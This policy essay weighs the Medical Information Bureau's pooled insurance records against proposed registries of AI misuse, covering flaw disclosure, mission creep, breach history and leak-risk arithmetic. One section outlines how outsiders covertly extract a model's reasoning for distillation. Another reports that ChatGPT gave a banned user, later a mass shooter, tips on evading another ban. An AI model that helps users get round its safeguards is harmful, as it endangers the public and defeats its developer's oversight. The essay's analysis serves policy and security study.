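Many of the objections to the Bureau arise because its records are about people. A code for high blood pressure can embarrass someone, and she may have trouble proving that it is wrong. A report of a jailbreak need not contain private information about anyone, and a company that doubts the report can run the text to see whether it works. The company may also be able to fix the weakness, which would make the record much less dangerous. On this view, AI companies should learn from software security, where people have reported and shared flaws for decades.

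*FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a system for reporting AI flaws that builds on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In this practice, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the details. *FLARE-AI* cites research finding that reports from outsiders have improved security and led companies to release fixes sooner. Flaws that affect several suppliers at once are harder to handle, because one supplier may be ready to publish before another has a fix. Such flaws may be the norm in AI, where the same attack often works on several companies' models. This overlap gives the companies a reason to share attack methods even if they never share anything about their users.

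The two kinds of registry also need secrecy for different lengths of time. The Bureau should keep a person's codes confidential permanently. Someone who reports a software flaw usually expects the details to become public eventually but wants the flaw fixed first. The Federation of American Scientists applies similar reasoning to dangerous AI capabilities. It wants Congress to set up an early warning system that would give defenders as much time as possible before information about a new capability becomes public.

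The weaker party also differs. At the Bureau it is the applicant, who faces hundreds of insurers with a shared file, while in flaw disclosure it is often the person reporting the flaw. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and co-authors write that even with FAR.AI's contacts, developers dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. Privacy advocates fear that companies will share too much about people, whereas Gleave objects that they do too little with what outsiders tell them about models.

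US agencies and industry groups have mostly followed the security precedent. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), issued a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which covers the protections for shared information and what the agency will do with it. The government has also been planning an AI version of an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Owners of water, finance and healthcare systems already exchange security warnings through such centers. The information technology industry's center, IT-ISAC, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centers should carry warnings about AI too.

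*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes a newer example, Gold Eagle, a White House clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. Gold Eagle shows that officials are willing to pool dangerous technical findings, though these are not necessarily weaknesses in the AI models themselves.

Software security is a good precedent for sharing red-team findings, but it does not settle what to do about records about people. Security centers exchange threat intelligence, which can include records of suspected attackers, so following their example would not necessarily keep people out of the registry. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange may include such records too. Douek describes a Stanford proposal for a body that would coordinate the fight against disinformation and be modeled on the financial industry's Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC).

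The Bureau could be the wrong precedent, and it could also make theft seem less serious than it is. Makers of ordinary software can usually issue a patch, but a dangerous capability in an AI model may have no such fix.

### Six points of disagreement

The three views part on six points:

1. The spread of uses. Privacy advocates expect new uses to follow from the mere existence of a large file, while the Forum's argument implies that members will resist them. The history of other registries should show how often a narrow purpose has lasted.
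2. The breach record. Critics of pooling expect a large store to attract thieves. MIB's assurance about stolen codes covers identity theft and fraud but not blackmail, so it matters whether anyone has broken into the Bureau or into similar files.
3. The danger of stored findings. People who favor the security precedent can point out that a fix makes a stolen flaw much less useful. That is reassuring only if the fix arrives before the thief uses it.
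4. The treatment of listed people. MIB relies on its dispute procedure and its ban on decisions based on a code alone. Its critics doubt that people find out about errors in time, or that busy companies check a match before acting on it.
5. The benefit. In a letter quoted in the Centre for Internet and Society's *Civil Liberties Groups Warn Proposed EU 'Terrorist Content' Rule a Threat*, civil-liberties groups complained that the public had no meaningful information about how well the terrorism database worked. The Bureau's survival suggests that insurers find it worth paying for, but does not reveal how much fraud it stops.
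6. Whether design can help. If new uses really are irresistible, as Goldman thought, good rules can only delay them. CDT and Douek are more hopeful about strict entry criteria and outside oversight, and MIB believes that its own rules already work. For red-team findings, much depends on whether companies can warn one another about an attack without storing a working copy where a thief could reach it.

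## How the uses of pooled data spread

Mission creep can mean that a registry collects more information, that its members find more uses for it, or that more people gain the right to search it. The uses of the Bureau's file grew a great deal. Its list of reportable facts shrank in some places and grew in others, and the right to search stayed almost entirely with insurers. Goldman's warning about "laudable" new goals was right about the insurers' own goals, but the file has been used much less for anyone else's.

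### What the Bureau collected

The Bureau's most notorious codes concerned people's private lives. According to the website AnnualMedicalReport.com, Joseph Wilberding, a former executive director of the Bureau, told the Senate Banking Committee that an "other" category had included "sexual deviation", drug addiction, alcoholism and hobbies such as auto racing. MIB quoted this account in its 2016 reply to the website. Wilberding probably said this in 1973, when the committee's consumer credit panel held the hearings on the Fair Credit Reporting Act that Westin cites.

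The website also says that "sexual deviation" covered homosexuality, effeminate behavior, bachelorhood, unmarried motherhood and infection with HIV. If the testimony dates from 1973, the last item cannot have come from it, because scientists identified HIV only in the 1980s. The list is therefore poor evidence of what the term covered. The main claim is better supported, since Westin independently recorded a code for sexual deviance.

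By 1976 the Bureau had made that code optional, so members could presumably still report it. In 2016 MIB went further, saying it had no information on sexual deviation, in its codes "or otherwise", and no genetic test results. It has no code specifically for HIV, but members may report a positive test under codes that also cover other conditions.

MIB stopped keeping financial information and later resumed keeping some of it. In 2016 MIB said it held nothing on a person's credit history except a code for a recent bankruptcy. Its 2026 privacy policy lists "potential financial alerts", which may only be a vaguer name for the bankruptcy code. Applicants cannot check because the list of codes is secret.

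Westin also found codes for hereditary diseases, tuberculosis and mental disorders in the applicant's family. These codes described relatives who might never have applied for insurance or signed anything.

The most important addition was a record of insurers' searches, each of which shows that someone has applied for a policy. In 1998 an insurer could pay an extra five cents to see every search on its applicant in the previous two years. Searches for lost policies now use the same record, so the record of an application lasts longer than any medical code.

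An AI registry would produce a similar by-product. If Company B checked every new customer against it, the search log would become a list of Company B's customers. Competitors would want that list, and the police might too.

Within a few years of the Senate hearings, the Bureau dropped the requirement to report its most intrusive categories, so outside pressure probably played a part. It also accumulated more identifiers, some financial information and a long record of who applied for insurance and when.

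### What insurers used it for

The uses of the Bureau's pooled data clearly grew. Its staff described most of the additions at the 1998 Society of Actuaries session, where they were trying to interest insurers in services that few people knew about.

| Date | Addition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 or 1972 (the speakers gave both) | Center for Medico-Actuarial Statistics | Studies of illness and death rates |
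| Late 1970s | Study of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder | The first such study to find its cases in the Bureau's file |
| 1978 | Health Claims Index | Shows whether a claimant has also claimed from other insurers |
| Mid-1980s | Network opened to outside firms | Carries laboratory results, driving records and other messages |
| In use by 1998 | Alerts after a policy is issued | Tell an insurer about new reports on someone it has already accepted |
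| In use by 1998 | Insurance Activity Index | Shows how often insurers have searched for an applicant |
| In use by 1998 | Disability Insurance Records Service | Shows what disability cover an applicant has or has sought |
| Planned in 1998 | Life claims index | Would pool claims made after a death |
| Planned in 1998 | Studies of buyers and agents | Would draw on applications passing through the network |

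The statistics center began as a way to use the Bureau's idle computers. Insurers that had compiled the industry's death-rate studies no longer wanted the job, and a committee of actuaries and medical directors proposed that the Bureau take it over. In 1998 the center still had only nine staff and accounted for about 5 percent of the Bureau's operation.

At first the center mainly used data that insurers sent in for each study, but later it turned to the Bureau's own file. For a study of alcohol abuse, it selected people who had received any of four codes for heavy drinking or abnormal liver tests in the previous seven years. It then asked insurers whether each person's policy was still in force and, if not, when and why it had ended. The study covered about 131,000 records. Insurers had filed the codes to catch applicants who hid a drinking problem, and the center used them to measure how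 drinking affects lifespan.

That research is useful, and MIB says it now prepares studies with people's authorization and removes identifying information. But a new use can require new data. For its annual studies, the center kept a separate file with policy numbers, which the main file did not contain, so insurers could connect each code to what later happened to the customer.

Before the claims index, the Bureau's pooled records had mostly affected whether someone could buy a policy and at what price. The index could also affect whether an insurer paid a claim. It gave a claims manager the names of other companies with a claim from the same person, along with the claim numbers and the date of the loss. The insurers could then share the cost of investigating.

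The uses furthest from the Bureau's original purpose came through its computer network. Insurers had connected their computers to the Bureau to search its file, and in the mid-1980s the Bureau let laboratories, firms that sell driving records and other suppliers use the same connections. By 1998 it was using laboratory results sent through the network to study low-risk customers. It also hoped that agents would send whole applications to insurers through it, so that it could study who bought insurance and which agents sold it. That would have been closer to market research than to catching concealment. MIB's 2026 policy does not mention studies of buyers or agents, although its monthly index of applications is loosely similar.

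Detwiler's account supports the argument that each further use costs little once someone has paid to collect the records. He told the actuaries that the Bureau's name-matching software let it enter "new databases very quickly". Although the Bureau was a not-for-profit owned by its customers, it also had a reason to want more business. Detwiler called the alerts sent after a policy is issued a significant source of revenue, and the Bureau had hired its first full-time marketing person in 1994.

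The members had a say in this growth. Before going ahead with the life claims index, the Bureau and a claims association asked companies whether they wanted one. About 42 percent said yes, and another 23 percent said they would join if others did. This gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's view that members influence a registry's scope, but these members wanted a broader one. Smaller companies objected mainly that the index would not be worth the effort.

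Some new uses would also have protected the people on file, which is an argument against limiting the Bureau to its original purpose. Between July 1994 and the spring of 1995, insurers ran more than 150 searches on one man because his former wife and her son were applying for insurance on his life. Companies issued more than $7 million in coverage. Nobody had filed a coded report on him, so the Bureau's original service would have shown nothing wrong. Detwiler said the insurers that issued the policies had not used the activity index.

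Under its current policy, MIB uses the data in its main services "solely to detect and deter insurance fraud", or for members' compliance work and "quality improvement functions". The policy also lists the search for lost policies and the index of applications. "Quality improvement" could cover many things, and MIB reserves the right to change the policy at any time. Still, although the uses have multiplied, almost all of those listed concern insurance.

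### Who could search it

MIB said in 2016 that only member insurers could search the database. Its 2026 policy also lets members' reinsurers and contractors, some of them outside the United States and Canada, receive the data. The laboratories and other suppliers that joined the network in the 1980s could send data through it, but nothing in the 1998 session suggests that they could search the coded file.

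Members now use the file for more kinds of decisions than the founders did. They check it when assessing applications for life, health, disability, critical illness and long-term care insurance. If someone tells a life insurer about an episode of depression, a disability insurer may see the resulting code when that person later applies for cover.

The government can obtain information from MIB in limited circumstances. MIB generally releases a person's file to an outsider only with that person's permission or under a federal grand jury subpoena or a court order. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and other agencies can also obtain information for investigations of international terrorism by certifying that they need it. MIB considers such requests "extremely unlikely" because its records contain so little. It does not state in its policy how many requests of any kind it has received.

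MIB's policy gives employers no access. Employers learned about workers' health from insurers in the 1970s, but Westin traced this to claims on company health plans. They also learned about it from Retail Credit, an investigative company whose findings reached the Bureau through insurers. In 1970 Retail Credit completed more than a million reports on job applicants and candidates for promotion, and it kept 45 million records in its branch offices. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 1974 that the company let people think it was investigating them for one job or policy, when it was keeping the file for any later customer. Its chief executive defended its methods before the Senate.

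Retail Credit and the Bureau held some of the same gossip, but only Retail Credit sold it to employers. Ownership probably explains much of the difference. Retail Credit earned more with each new type of customer. The Bureau's member insurers would have gained little by admitting employers, and would have risked a scandal over a file they relied on. The Forum has a stronger case on this point, because the members' self-interest did help to keep outsiders away.

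A members-only rule would restrict the use of data from an AI registry less than it restricts the use of the Medical Information Bureau's data. Life insurers mostly sell insurance, but the Forum's members include companies that run email services, app stores, cloud computing and the world's largest online shop. If Google or Amazon learned that a competitor had banned someone from a chatbot, it could act on that information in businesses unrelated to AI. The Forum's rules limit members to safety and security purposes, but those could plausibly include closing an email account.

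### Registries built by online platforms

GIFCT widened the range of material its database covers. At first each company applied its own definition, and then GIFCT relied mainly on the United Nations list of terrorist groups as a common standard. In March 2019 a gunman who belonged to no listed group killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live. GIFCT then developed a procedure for adding footage made by attackers or their accomplices, whether or not they belong to a listed group. In 2021 it announced that it would also cover attackers' manifestos, branded terrorist publications and links to terrorist material.

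This is close to what CDT predicted in 2016, but the people who widened the criteria were partly correcting a bias. The UN list consists largely of Islamist groups, so relying on it left out most white supremacist violence. A company that had refused to help remove the Christchurch video would also have had trouble justifying that. A database can expand a long way through additions that are each easy to defend. Membership also grew, from four founding companies to more than thirty.

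The Tech Coalition, an industry group that fights child sexual abuse online, launched Lantern in November 2023 so that platforms could warn one another about suspected abusers. Earlier databases in this field mostly held hashes of known images, but Lantern also includes "signals" about accounts, such as usernames and email addresses. This makes it the nearest existing equivalent of a registry of banned AI users. The Tech Coalition says a signal is a reason to investigate and does not prove abuse. The Bureau says much the same about its codes.

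Lantern's purpose has stayed the same, but its membership now includes payment firms, through a pilot, as well as social media and gaming companies. Adding payment firms makes sense because people who sell abuse material or extort children need to collect the money. But it also means a suspicion that began with a username on a gaming site could affect whether someone can send or receive payments.

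The Bureau found new uses for its file while limiting membership to one industry. Lantern brought in new industries, though its purpose stayed the same. A promise to keep an AI registry "narrow" would therefore need to limit its contents, purposes and membership separately, because limiting one does little to stop the others from expanding.

### Sharing about copied models

Within a year of starting its exchange, the Forum had also used the shared information to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts about biology and cyberattacks that could serve good or bad ends, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. This use resembles the work of the Bureau's statistics center and fits the agreement's stated purposes.

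Sharing information about model copying is more contentious. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6 that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models. The report relied on unnamed sources.

In this technique, called distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from February 2026, uses "adversarial" for copying by outsiders with covert or indirect access, often against the developer's terms of use.

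Copiers especially want a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before it answers. Developers usually hide most of these steps. According to the Forum, a copier may ask the model to explain its work on hard scientific problems, then collect the explanations in bulk. A copier can also give the model a draft chain of reasoning to correct, or ask it to grade another model's answers and explain the grades.

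The safety argument is that a copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. The Forum gives the example of a copied model that codes well but has learned little of the original's safety training, which could make cyberattacks easier. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, a think tank that favors government intervention, adds that Chinese companies are trying to distill leading American models into competing ones, some with possible military uses. Copying could also undermine the rest of the Forum's information sharing, because warning other companies about a would-be attacker does little good if the attacker can use an unguarded copy.

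The commercial motive is just as clear. Bloomberg Law described the targets as competitors who break the companies' terms of service to gain an edge. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that welcomed the effort, called the problem industrial espionage and the theft of proprietary information. A more skeptical commentary from a center at Fudan University in Shanghai referred to the "so-called" risk and noted that Anthropic had used its announcement about distillation to argue for American limits on chip exports to China.

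The Forum's own definitions depend largely on permission, which makes the two motives hard to separate. A copier that broke the terms of use would be a target even if it added excellent safeguards, while someone who stripped the safeguards from an openly licensed model would be doing authorized distillation. The safety concern is real, but if it were the only one, the companies would care mainly about what the copy can do and how well its developer protects it, rather than about permission.

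Whether this counts as mission creep depends on how one reads the agreement of March 2025. It covers attempts to gain "unauthorized access" to models, which arguably includes opening false accounts to copy a model. But when the Frontier Model Forum described the agreement in May 2026, its examples did not include distillation. So the companies may have extended the exchange to a new subject, with a lot of money at stake, without changing their rules. This would not have been mission creep at the Bureau, because insurers founded it to protect their own money. It matters more for an exchange justified by risks to the public.

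Sharing could also harm honest users. The Forum acknowledges that people use every one of these methods for benign purposes, which makes copying hard to detect. A university researcher who collects thousands of explanations to study how a model reasons could look much like someone copying it. If the companies share account details, a mistaken suspicion at one could lead all three to cut off the researcher's access.

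The sharing also raises a competition question, because three leading firms are exchanging information about rivals. The International Center for Law & Economics cited the April sharing in comments on antitrust law, as one of several signs that companies are unsure how far they may cooperate. It also cited an argument that this uncertainty may keep OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's unreleased models. Their joint evaluation in 2025 covered only released ones. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. If Congress defined security loosely, such a law could also protect cooperation that mainly keeps competitors out.

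By September the companies had warned the authorities about distillation attacks, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Martindale's article suggests that direct copying may be fairly easy to stop, but that copiers can also buy conversations from third parties. To trace those sales, the companies would have to investigate the sellers as well as suspicious accounts on their own services.

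### Police and courts

The new uses that are hardest to refuse may come from outside the industry. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as Ali recounts in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI had already banned the attacker from ChatGPT. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), summarizing a Mother Jones investigation, says ChatGPT gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban.

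Until then, OpenAI's policy was to consider telling the police when its reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company had flagged the attacker's conversations but failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The suit also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised after the attack, despite public apologies from its chief executive, Sam Altman.

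British Columbia's attorney general also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The federal government said the revelations raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and the company was contesting that order at the end of October (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). By then, mainly the pressure on OpenAI had changed, since the lawsuit, the request to the federal government and the order were all unresolved.

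OpenAI kept its record of the ban to enforce its own rules. After eight deaths, the province says the company should have used that record to alert the police, and few people would want to tell the victims' families otherwise. This is the pattern Goldman described, but preventing deaths is a far more compelling goal than collecting child support.

But requiring companies to report everyone they ban for violent talk would mostly give the police names of people who were never going to hurt anyone. If companies banned 10,000 such users a year and ten of them later attacked someone, the police would receive 999 wrong names for every right one. Those figures are invented, but attacks are rare enough that the real ratio is probably lopsided too. A higher threshold for reporting would spare most of these people but would sometimes miss an attacker.

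The case offers limited support for a shared registry. A registry helps when someone banned by one company moves to another, but OpenAI already had its own record of this attacker. The province alleges failures in how OpenAI handled the information it had.

A registry would, however, make it easier for the police to find out whether AI companies have banned a suspect. At present, an investigator has to ask each company separately. With a registry, a single request or court order could cover all of them. MIB expects little interest from counterterrorism investigators because its file contains little of use to them, but a list of people whom AI companies suspect of extortion, cyberattacks or planned violence would be among the first places an investigator looked.

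Courts can also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright lawsuit to which the users were not parties. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A court could similarly order a registry to keep and hand over an entry marked for deletion in May 2028 because of a lawsuit between other people.

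## Breaches of pooled personal records

No breach of the Bureau is publicly known. Searches of state breach notices, news reports and court records for "MIB Group", "MIB Inc." and "Medical Information Bureau" found none. Critics fear that pooling records attracts thieves, and other pools of personal records have leaked, in some cases to thieves who had accounts.

### The Bureau's clean record

Companies must tell the Hawaii Office of Consumer Protection about any breach that affects at least 1,000 Hawaii residents. The office's *Security Breach Notices* cover 2007 to April 2024 and list more than a dozen life insurers, but not the Bureau. A theft of the Bureau's whole file would probably have met that threshold. In 1998 the Bureau held codes on 3 or 4 percent of Americans and Canadians, and the same share of Hawaii's population of about 1.4 million would be more than 40,000 people.

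A smaller theft might not appear on the list. Only about one American in 240 lives in Hawaii, so a breach spread evenly across the country would have to affect about 240,000 people to reach the threshold. The list omits a 2021 breach at ISO Claims Services, a supplier of motor vehicle reports, which affected 117,801 people according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*.

California has a lower threshold. Companies that notify more than 500 residents of a breach must file a sample notice there, according to the California Attorney General's *Search Data Security Breaches*. About one American in nine lives in California, so a nationwide breach of around 4,500 people's records would normally require a filing. But this requirement only took effect in January 2012, as the blogger Dissent (2011) noted in *California Amendment Mandates A.G. Notification For Major Data Breaches*.

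Massachusetts, where MIB has its headquarters, has collected data breach reports since 2007. It received 2,198 in 2025 alone, according to the Massachusetts Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation's *Data Breach Notification Reports*, so a search could miss a minor one. The Bureau was already 105 years old when the collection began, and no breach notification law would have required it to tell anyone if a drawer of its index cards had been stolen in 1950.

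Even now, a thief could take data from MIB without MIB appearing on any list of breaches. California's rule covers only unencrypted data. MIB compares its codes to simple encryption, which probably would not satisfy a regulator, but it says it also uses standard encryption. If a thief took properly encrypted files, MIB might not have to notify anyone, though the theft would also do little harm.

The Massachusetts General Court's *Duty to report known security breach or unauthorized use of personal information* requires a body that stores data it doesn't own to notify the owner of a breach. If insurers own what they report to the Bureau, the public might learn of a breach there only through letters from insurers. An underwriter who looked up a neighbor out of curiosity would attract even less attention, because the Bureau's computers would process it as an ordinary search.

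MIB's public statements do not quite rule out a breach. On a page about medical identity theft, MIB says it knows of no case in which such theft corrupted its database. That statement covers false information getting in, for instance when an impostor's illness ends up in someone else's file, but not whether anyone has copied the true information. In a recent lawsuit over a different issue, MIB agreed to pay $2.425 million to settle claims that it had not fully told people where the information in their files came from, according to ClassAction.org's *$2.425M MIB Group Settlement Resolves Lawsuit Over Alleged Failure*.

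Even a fairly risky database could easily go nineteen years without a known breach. If the Bureau had a 3 percent chance of a reportable breach each year, it would have a 56 percent chance of getting from 2007 to 2026 without one. At 1 percent a year, that chance would be 83 percent. The clean record therefore favors a 1 percent risk over a 3 percent risk by a factor of only about one and a half. It is strong evidence only against much higher risks, such as 15 percent a year, at which a run that long would happen less than one time in twenty.

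The Bureau may also have avoided breaches because few thieves want its records. MIB argues that medical identity thieves would have "little interest" in its files, which lack the health plan numbers needed to get treatment in another person's name. MIB also does not list bank or card numbers among the data it holds. Relatively few companies can search the file, and most of what they find is short codes.

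This argument works better for the medical codes than for the Social Security numbers and other identifiers that MIB also collects, which identity thieves do want. The identifiers probably cover far more people than the codes do, because MIB keeps identifiers after it deletes the codes and healthy applicants usually have no codes. Helping families find lost policies may be a benign reason to keep the identifiers, but keeping them increases the amount of data a thief could steal.

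### Thieves with accounts

ClaimSearch, the database most like the Bureau's, has had a breach. Insurers that cover homes, cars and businesses use it to pool their claims and spot fraud. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) runs it. It resembles the Bureau's index of health claims but is much larger. In 2012 it held 804 million claims and served 93 percent of the US insurance industry, according to Verisk's *ISO ClaimSearch Surpasses 800 Million Claims* (2012). State fraud bureaus and law enforcement agencies also used it.

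In July 2015 the manager of ClaimSearch warned people in an ISO database that unauthorized individuals might have viewed their information, including birth dates, Social Security numbers, driver's license numbers and policy numbers (ISO, *Important information regarding your insurance data*, 2015). A county prosecutor in New Jersey had been investigating, and law enforcement had asked ISO to delay telling anyone. ISO offered a year of free credit monitoring.

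ISO did not disclose how many people it wrote to. Dissent (2015) pointed out in *Insurance Services Office database breached; insurance data accessed* that it was unclear whether the culprit was an insider or an outside attacker. ISO's phrase "suspected unauthorized use of insurance data" fits misuse of an account better than a break-in, but does not rule one out.

The case of ChoicePoint, a major supplier of consumer data to insurers, is much clearer. Thieves opened accounts with it by posing as small businesses, according to CBS News' *ChoicePoint To Pay $15M Over Breach*, which gave them access to its records without having to defeat its computer security. ChoicePoint discovered this more than four months before it told the public in February 2005, according to Fox News' *ChoicePoint to Pay $15M in Customer Data Theft Settlement*. The first estimate was 145,000 victims, later raised to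 more than 163,000. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) attributes at least 800 cases of identity theft to the breach.

The FTC charged that ChoicePoint had not used reasonable procedures to screen its subscribers (Carlson, *ChoicePoints Data Breach Fine Sets Record*, 2006). In 2006 the company agreed to pay $5 million to consumers and a $10 million civil penalty, which the FTC called the largest in its history. ChoicePoint did not admit liability (ThinkAdvisor, *ChoicePoint Hit With Fine Over Data Breach*, 2006). According to the FTC, the settlement also required the company to supply reports only to legitimate businesses and to have outside experts audit its security every other year until 2026.

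Sixteen years after the ChoicePoint scandal, an impostor used a similar trick on ISO Claims Services, which has the same address as ISO. The company told the Maine Attorney General that between July 5 and September 27, 2021, the impostor got into a portal for motor vehicle reports using credentials that seemed to belong to real businesses. The impostor already had some information about the victims and used it to request their reports, which contained driver's license numbers.

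A thief can therefore copy a database slowly even if it allows only one search at a time. The ISO impostor obtained records on an average of about 1,400 people a day for twelve weeks. The Bureau handled about 65,000 searches a day in 1998, so 1,400 more would have raised its traffic by only about 2 percent. A thief would need each person's name, date of birth and place of birth, which earlier breaches elsewhere may well have supplied.

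The Bureau has fewer customers to check than a company like ChoicePoint, and a fake life insurer is harder to set up than a fake small business. An impostor is also unlikely to pass for one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. But screening would become harder if an AI registry admitted hundreds of small developers, some only a few months old. Screening can't stop a real employee from misusing an account, or an outsider from using an employee's stolen password.

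### Break-ins from outside

Between May and July 2017, intruders broke into a database at Equifax, the credit bureau that grew out of Retail Credit, through a known flaw in web software that Equifax had failed to fix. The breach affected about 147 million people. According to the lawsuit *Donnelly v. Equifax Inc. et al*, the intruders gained access to names, addresses and Social Security numbers.

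That is about 900 times as many people as in the ChoicePoint case. Thieves who use a customer's account can usually take only what a customer can request, and someone may notice before they finish, while intruders who reach the database can copy all of it. So a registry has to guard against both a fairly likely loss of some records through its members' accounts and a less likely loss of all of them.

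In March 2026 a hacker seems to have extracted data from P3 Global Intel, a part of Navigate360 that handles tips for Crime Stoppers programs, police forces, schools and the US military. The hacker claimed to have taken over a customer's account by deception and then exploited a software flaw to get the data, as Satter (2026) reported in *Hacker says they compromised millions of confidential police tips*. P3's file resembles a collection of misuse reports with names attached, because it consists largely of unproved accusations against identifiable people.

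The stolen data contained 8.3 million records from 1987 to 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *Millions of ‘anonymous’ crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack*. They included Social Security numbers and criminal histories of people whom tipsters had accused, and personal details of tipsters who had expected to stay anonymous. One stolen report repeatedly gives the full name of a middle-school student whom bullies had called "the school shooter". A parent had reported that their child was afraid of him. Police checked on the boy, and he went to a hospital for a mental evaluation.

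A seven-year limit like the Bureau's would have kept the hacker from accessing most of those 38 years of records. It would also have spared people accused decades earlier, perhaps wrongly.

In a note left with the data, the hacker expressed hatred of the police and did not seem to be after money. MIB's argument that its codes are useless for fraud does not address thieves with motives like this. A list of people banned by AI companies could attract someone who wanted to expose the companies, or who thought they were spying on their users, even if the entries had no resale value.

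P3's parent company had said that nobody had breached its tools in 20 years. After the theft, its chief executive said the company had not confirmed that anyone had obtained sensitive information. The company confirmed the breach only in October, according to CP24's *Privacy commissioner opens investigation into Crime Stoppers data breach* (2026). By then the broadcaster CBC had reported that the data included 1.5 million Canadian tips. If the hacker had kept quiet, P3 might still look as safe as the Bureau does.

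More than 850,000 of the Canadian tips contained identifying information, and at least seven Crime Stoppers chapters suspended work after the breach became public, according to Beinsure's *Crime Stoppers data breach exposes 1.5 mn tips* (2026). Police forces in Ontario and Manitoba also stopped directing people to the service or taking tips through it. A voluntary AI registry could lose contributors in the same way, since a company whose reports have just leaked has little reason to send more.

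Another theft, in 2023, affected many insurers at once. Thieves found a flaw in MOVEit, a Progress Software program for sending large files. One of its users was Pension Benefit Information (PBI), which helps insurers and pension funds learn which of their customers have died. According to a notice published by the Maine Attorney General, the thieves took Social Security numbers from PBI, including those of people whose data came from Milliman Solutions, another supplier to insurers. Milliman's affected clients included the life insurers CMFG and Foresters, many of whose customers had probably never heard of Milliman or PBI.

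Hawaii's list gives an idea of how far the problem spread. Sixteen insurance groups reported hacking there between June 23 and September 15, 2023, compared with none in the same weeks of 2022. Most of the entries don't name a supplier or a program, so some may be unrelated, but so many reports at once are unlikely to be a coincidence. Insurers that rely on the same supplier or software can lose their records together even if they never agreed to pool them.

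### How much risk a pool adds

A simple calculation shows how much the risk from a breach depends on where the copies are kept. Suppose six AI companies each hold 10,000 person records. Each company has a 3 percent annual chance of a breach, and a central hub would have a 1 percent chance. Breaches are independent, and each one exposes everything stored in that place. These figures are illustrative, and the hub's lower risk assumes that it has specialist staff and little other business to distract them.

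If the companies keep their records apart, each record has a 3 percent chance of leaking in a year, so the expected loss is 1,800 of the 60,000 records.

Suppose the companies also send their records to a hub that members can search but not download. A record stays safe only if both its own company and the hub avoid a breach. The chance of that is 0.97 × 0.99, or about 96 percent, so the risk of exposure is about 4 percent.

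If every company also keeps a full copy of the pool, a record stays safe only if all six companies and the hub avoid a breach. The chance of that is 0.97⁶ × 0.99, or about 82.5 percent, so the risk rises to about 17.5 percent.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk to one record | Expected yearly loss | Chance that all 60,000 leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records | 3% | 1,800 records | Less than one in a billion |
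| Search-only hub | About 4% | About 2,380 records | 1% |
| Hub and a full copy at every company | About 17.5% | About 10,500 records | About 17.5% |

The search-only hub adds just under one percentage point to each record's risk, which may be acceptable if it catches a useful amount of misuse. The 1 percent chance of losing every record at once is harder to accept, since that risk hardly exists when the companies keep their records apart. If the hub were no safer than its members, each record's risk would be about 6 percent and the chance of losing everything would be 3 percent.

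Full copies are much riskier, and the hub adds little to that risk. Even without the hub, six full copies would put each record at a risk of almost 17 percent. If 120 members each held a copy, the chance of a complete leak within a year would be 97 percent. It therefore matters whether the Forum's members keep copies of what they receive, which the Forum has not said.

If a government office received a copy, thieves could try to steal it from there too. In June 2026, hackers posted terabytes of data on the dark web after breaking into the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of US state insurance regulators (Sellers, 2026, *Terabytes of data dumped on the dark web*).

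If the companies deleted their own records and relied entirely on the hub, the expected loss would fall to 600 records a year. They are unlikely to do this, because each company needs its own evidence to defend a ban or answer an appeal.

The figures for the search-only hub also assume that members' accounts would not help a thief, but the ChoicePoint and P3 cases suggest otherwise. If one in ten intruders who break into a member company extract the whole pool through its account, each record's risk rises from about 4 percent to 5.4 percent, and the chance of losing everything from 1 percent to 2.8 percent. With 120 members instead of six, the chance of losing everything would be 31 percent. In that case, limiting how much any one account can retrieve could matter more than strengthening the hub's other defenses.

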